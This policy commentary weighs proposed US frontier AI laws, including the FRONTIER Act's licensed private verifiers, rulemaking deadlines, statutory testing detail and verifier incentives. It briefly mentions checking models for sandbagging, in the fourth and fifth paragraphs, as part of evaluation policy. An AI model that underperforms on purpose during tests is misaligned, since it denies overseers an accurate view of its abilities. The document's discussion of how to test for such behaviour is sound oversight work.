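The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal blueprint, warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release. It also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors, because with only about five frontier labs to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent. This is a good argument for the SAFE AI draft's embedded evaluators, if Congress funds them.

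The LessWrong article *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint. The July bill would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to write the requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing rules for verifiers and the criteria for substantial modifications. The FDA took eight years to define "adequate and well-controlled", even though it already had a staff and an established kind of trial to describe. A rushed regulation would probably repeat the statute's general wording, leaving verifiers to work out the specific requirements.

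Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see its open wording as an advantage. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law", because capabilities and best practices change. It also thinks private specialists have more capacity than the government and would compete to do the job well. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", and that verifiers should answer for real-world outcomes.

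The argument against writing test details into law holds for benchmarks and token budgets, which change quickly. A statute that set the token limit at 10 million in 2025 would already be producing misleading results. The argument is weaker for requirements that change slowly, such as identifying the exact model version, matching a realistic attacker and checking for sandbagging. The EU's Code includes duties on elicitation and sandbagging without naming any benchmarks, so developers can meet them with whatever methods are best at the time.

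When developers pay the verifiers that judge them, competition among verifiers could improve testing or weaken it. It could reward the verifiers that are best at finding dangerous abilities, but only if developers, insurers or the government want those abilities found. Otherwise it is likely to reward speed and low prices. The July bill bars verifiers with conflicts of interest and puts verifiers' licenses at risk if their methods become outdated. Both rules would help, but they would help more if the bill also set a minimum testing standard for all verifiers instead of leaving that to the Under Secretary.
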